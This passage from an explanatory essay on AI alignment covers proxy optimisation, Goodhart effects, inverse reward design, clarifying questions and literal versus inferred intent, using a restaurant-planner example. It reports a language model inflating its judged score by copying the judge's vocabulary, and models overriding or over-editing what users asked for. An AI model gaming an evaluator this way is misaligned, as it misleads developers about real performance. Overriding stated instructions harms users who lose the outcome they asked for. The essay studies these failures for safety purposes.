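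This is convincing if the proxy score is the only evidence, but people can judge plans without having a formula for their preferences. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a language model's score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because it adopted the judge's vocabulary. A separate measure of how precisely the system identified defects didn't change, which exposed the false improvement. Developers can search a little, get independent judgements of the results, and stop when the judgements get worse. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues' proof that true reward has at most one turning point makes that search easier.

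A planner can sometimes know in advance how far to optimise a proxy. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule that sets this limit from the number of comparisons the proxy is based on. The rule covers errors caused by too few comparisons, but the diner's missing travel time is a different kind of error.

The argument is strongest for rare and irreversible harm. If someone checks 100 plans and finds no disasters, the true rate could still be about 3%, and stopping after the first disaster may be too late. Revising the proxy periodically has the same weakness if the planner can do lasting damage between revisions.

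The proposed remedy is to leave a safety margin before the point where optimisation becomes too much, but a developer doesn't know where that point is. With proxy B, any optimisation would be too much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also treats severe harm as a plausible default, but the mathematical results behind this cover particular families of probability distributions and don't show how often real preferences and proxies behave that way. Limiting optimisation is still sensible when mistakes would be serious, but a developer has to choose the limit by judgement or find independent evidence for it.

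### Attributes a planner can't represent, and the cost of asking

Every method that uses questions or probabilities needs a way to represent what might be missing. If the planner's data contain no travel times, it can't represent uncertainty about whether each minute of travel subtracts 0 or 0.4 points, and its calculated regret for P will be zero. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work had no label for lava, and could avoid it only because lava affected the sensor readings in a way the robot's possible rewards could penalise. The researchers warn that the method probably wouldn't work if the terrain data were simple colour values.

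Showing people a whole plan can reveal goals missing from the list. A diner who sees the proposed restaurant on a map may object to the distance, even if the planner has no concept of distance. But this only works for problems people can notice in the plan. A diner with a peanut allergy, for example, can't tell from a menu whether the kitchen uses peanut oil.

Language models have a much larger vocabulary than a classical planner, so GATE can raise almost any topic that people write about, but it must choose which of thousands of possible questions to ask. Li and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between how well the model's choices match the user's and how much effort the user has to make.

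Regret gives a rough guide to when a question is worth that effort. Without an answer, the planner that picks Q risks losing 4 points, which the diner values at $8. A ten-second question is probably worth asking to avoid that, but a twenty-minute interview isn't. For a choice of school or medical treatment, a long interview could easily be worthwhile. The estimate accounts only for the uncertainties the planner has listed, so a planner that has overlooked an important one will stop asking too soon.

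### Literal obedience or inferred intent

A planner that looks beyond the stated list may also override something the person meant. The trained model in Kim and colleagues' study sometimes made overly aggressive changes, and one participant complained that it had removed an idea completely when asked to adjust it. The minimax regret planner also overrides the diner, who asked for the cheapest restaurant rated at least 3.8. That restaurant is P, but the planner chose Q because travel might matter. A diner who enjoys the journey would pay $8 more for no reason.

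OpenAI gives instructions more weight. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under the revision announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as normally the clearest signal of it. This describes intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of how often models balance the two well.

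"Ordinarily" allows exceptions, and inverse reward design suggests when to make them. If the diner had looked at P, Q and S and still set no travel limit, the planner should take the request almost at face value. With β = 1 in the earlier calculation, the probability that each minute of travel subtracts 0.4 points would fall to practically zero. If the diner was thinking only of local restaurants, the same request gives very little evidence about how they would view a fifty-minute journey. The two approaches therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both can give instructions great weight in the situations the person considered, but a planner usually has to guess which situations those were.

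A wrong guess does less harm if the planner shows its reasoning. It can tell the diner that P is the cheapest restaurant that meets the request, and that Q costs $8 more but is 45 minutes closer. The diner can then keep the original request or change it. When there's no time to ask, the planner has more reason to follow the literal instruction if the result is easy to undo, and more reason to hold back if it isn't. For example, following an instruction literally is much safer when booking a restaurant table that the diner can cancel for free than when buying a non-refundable flight.
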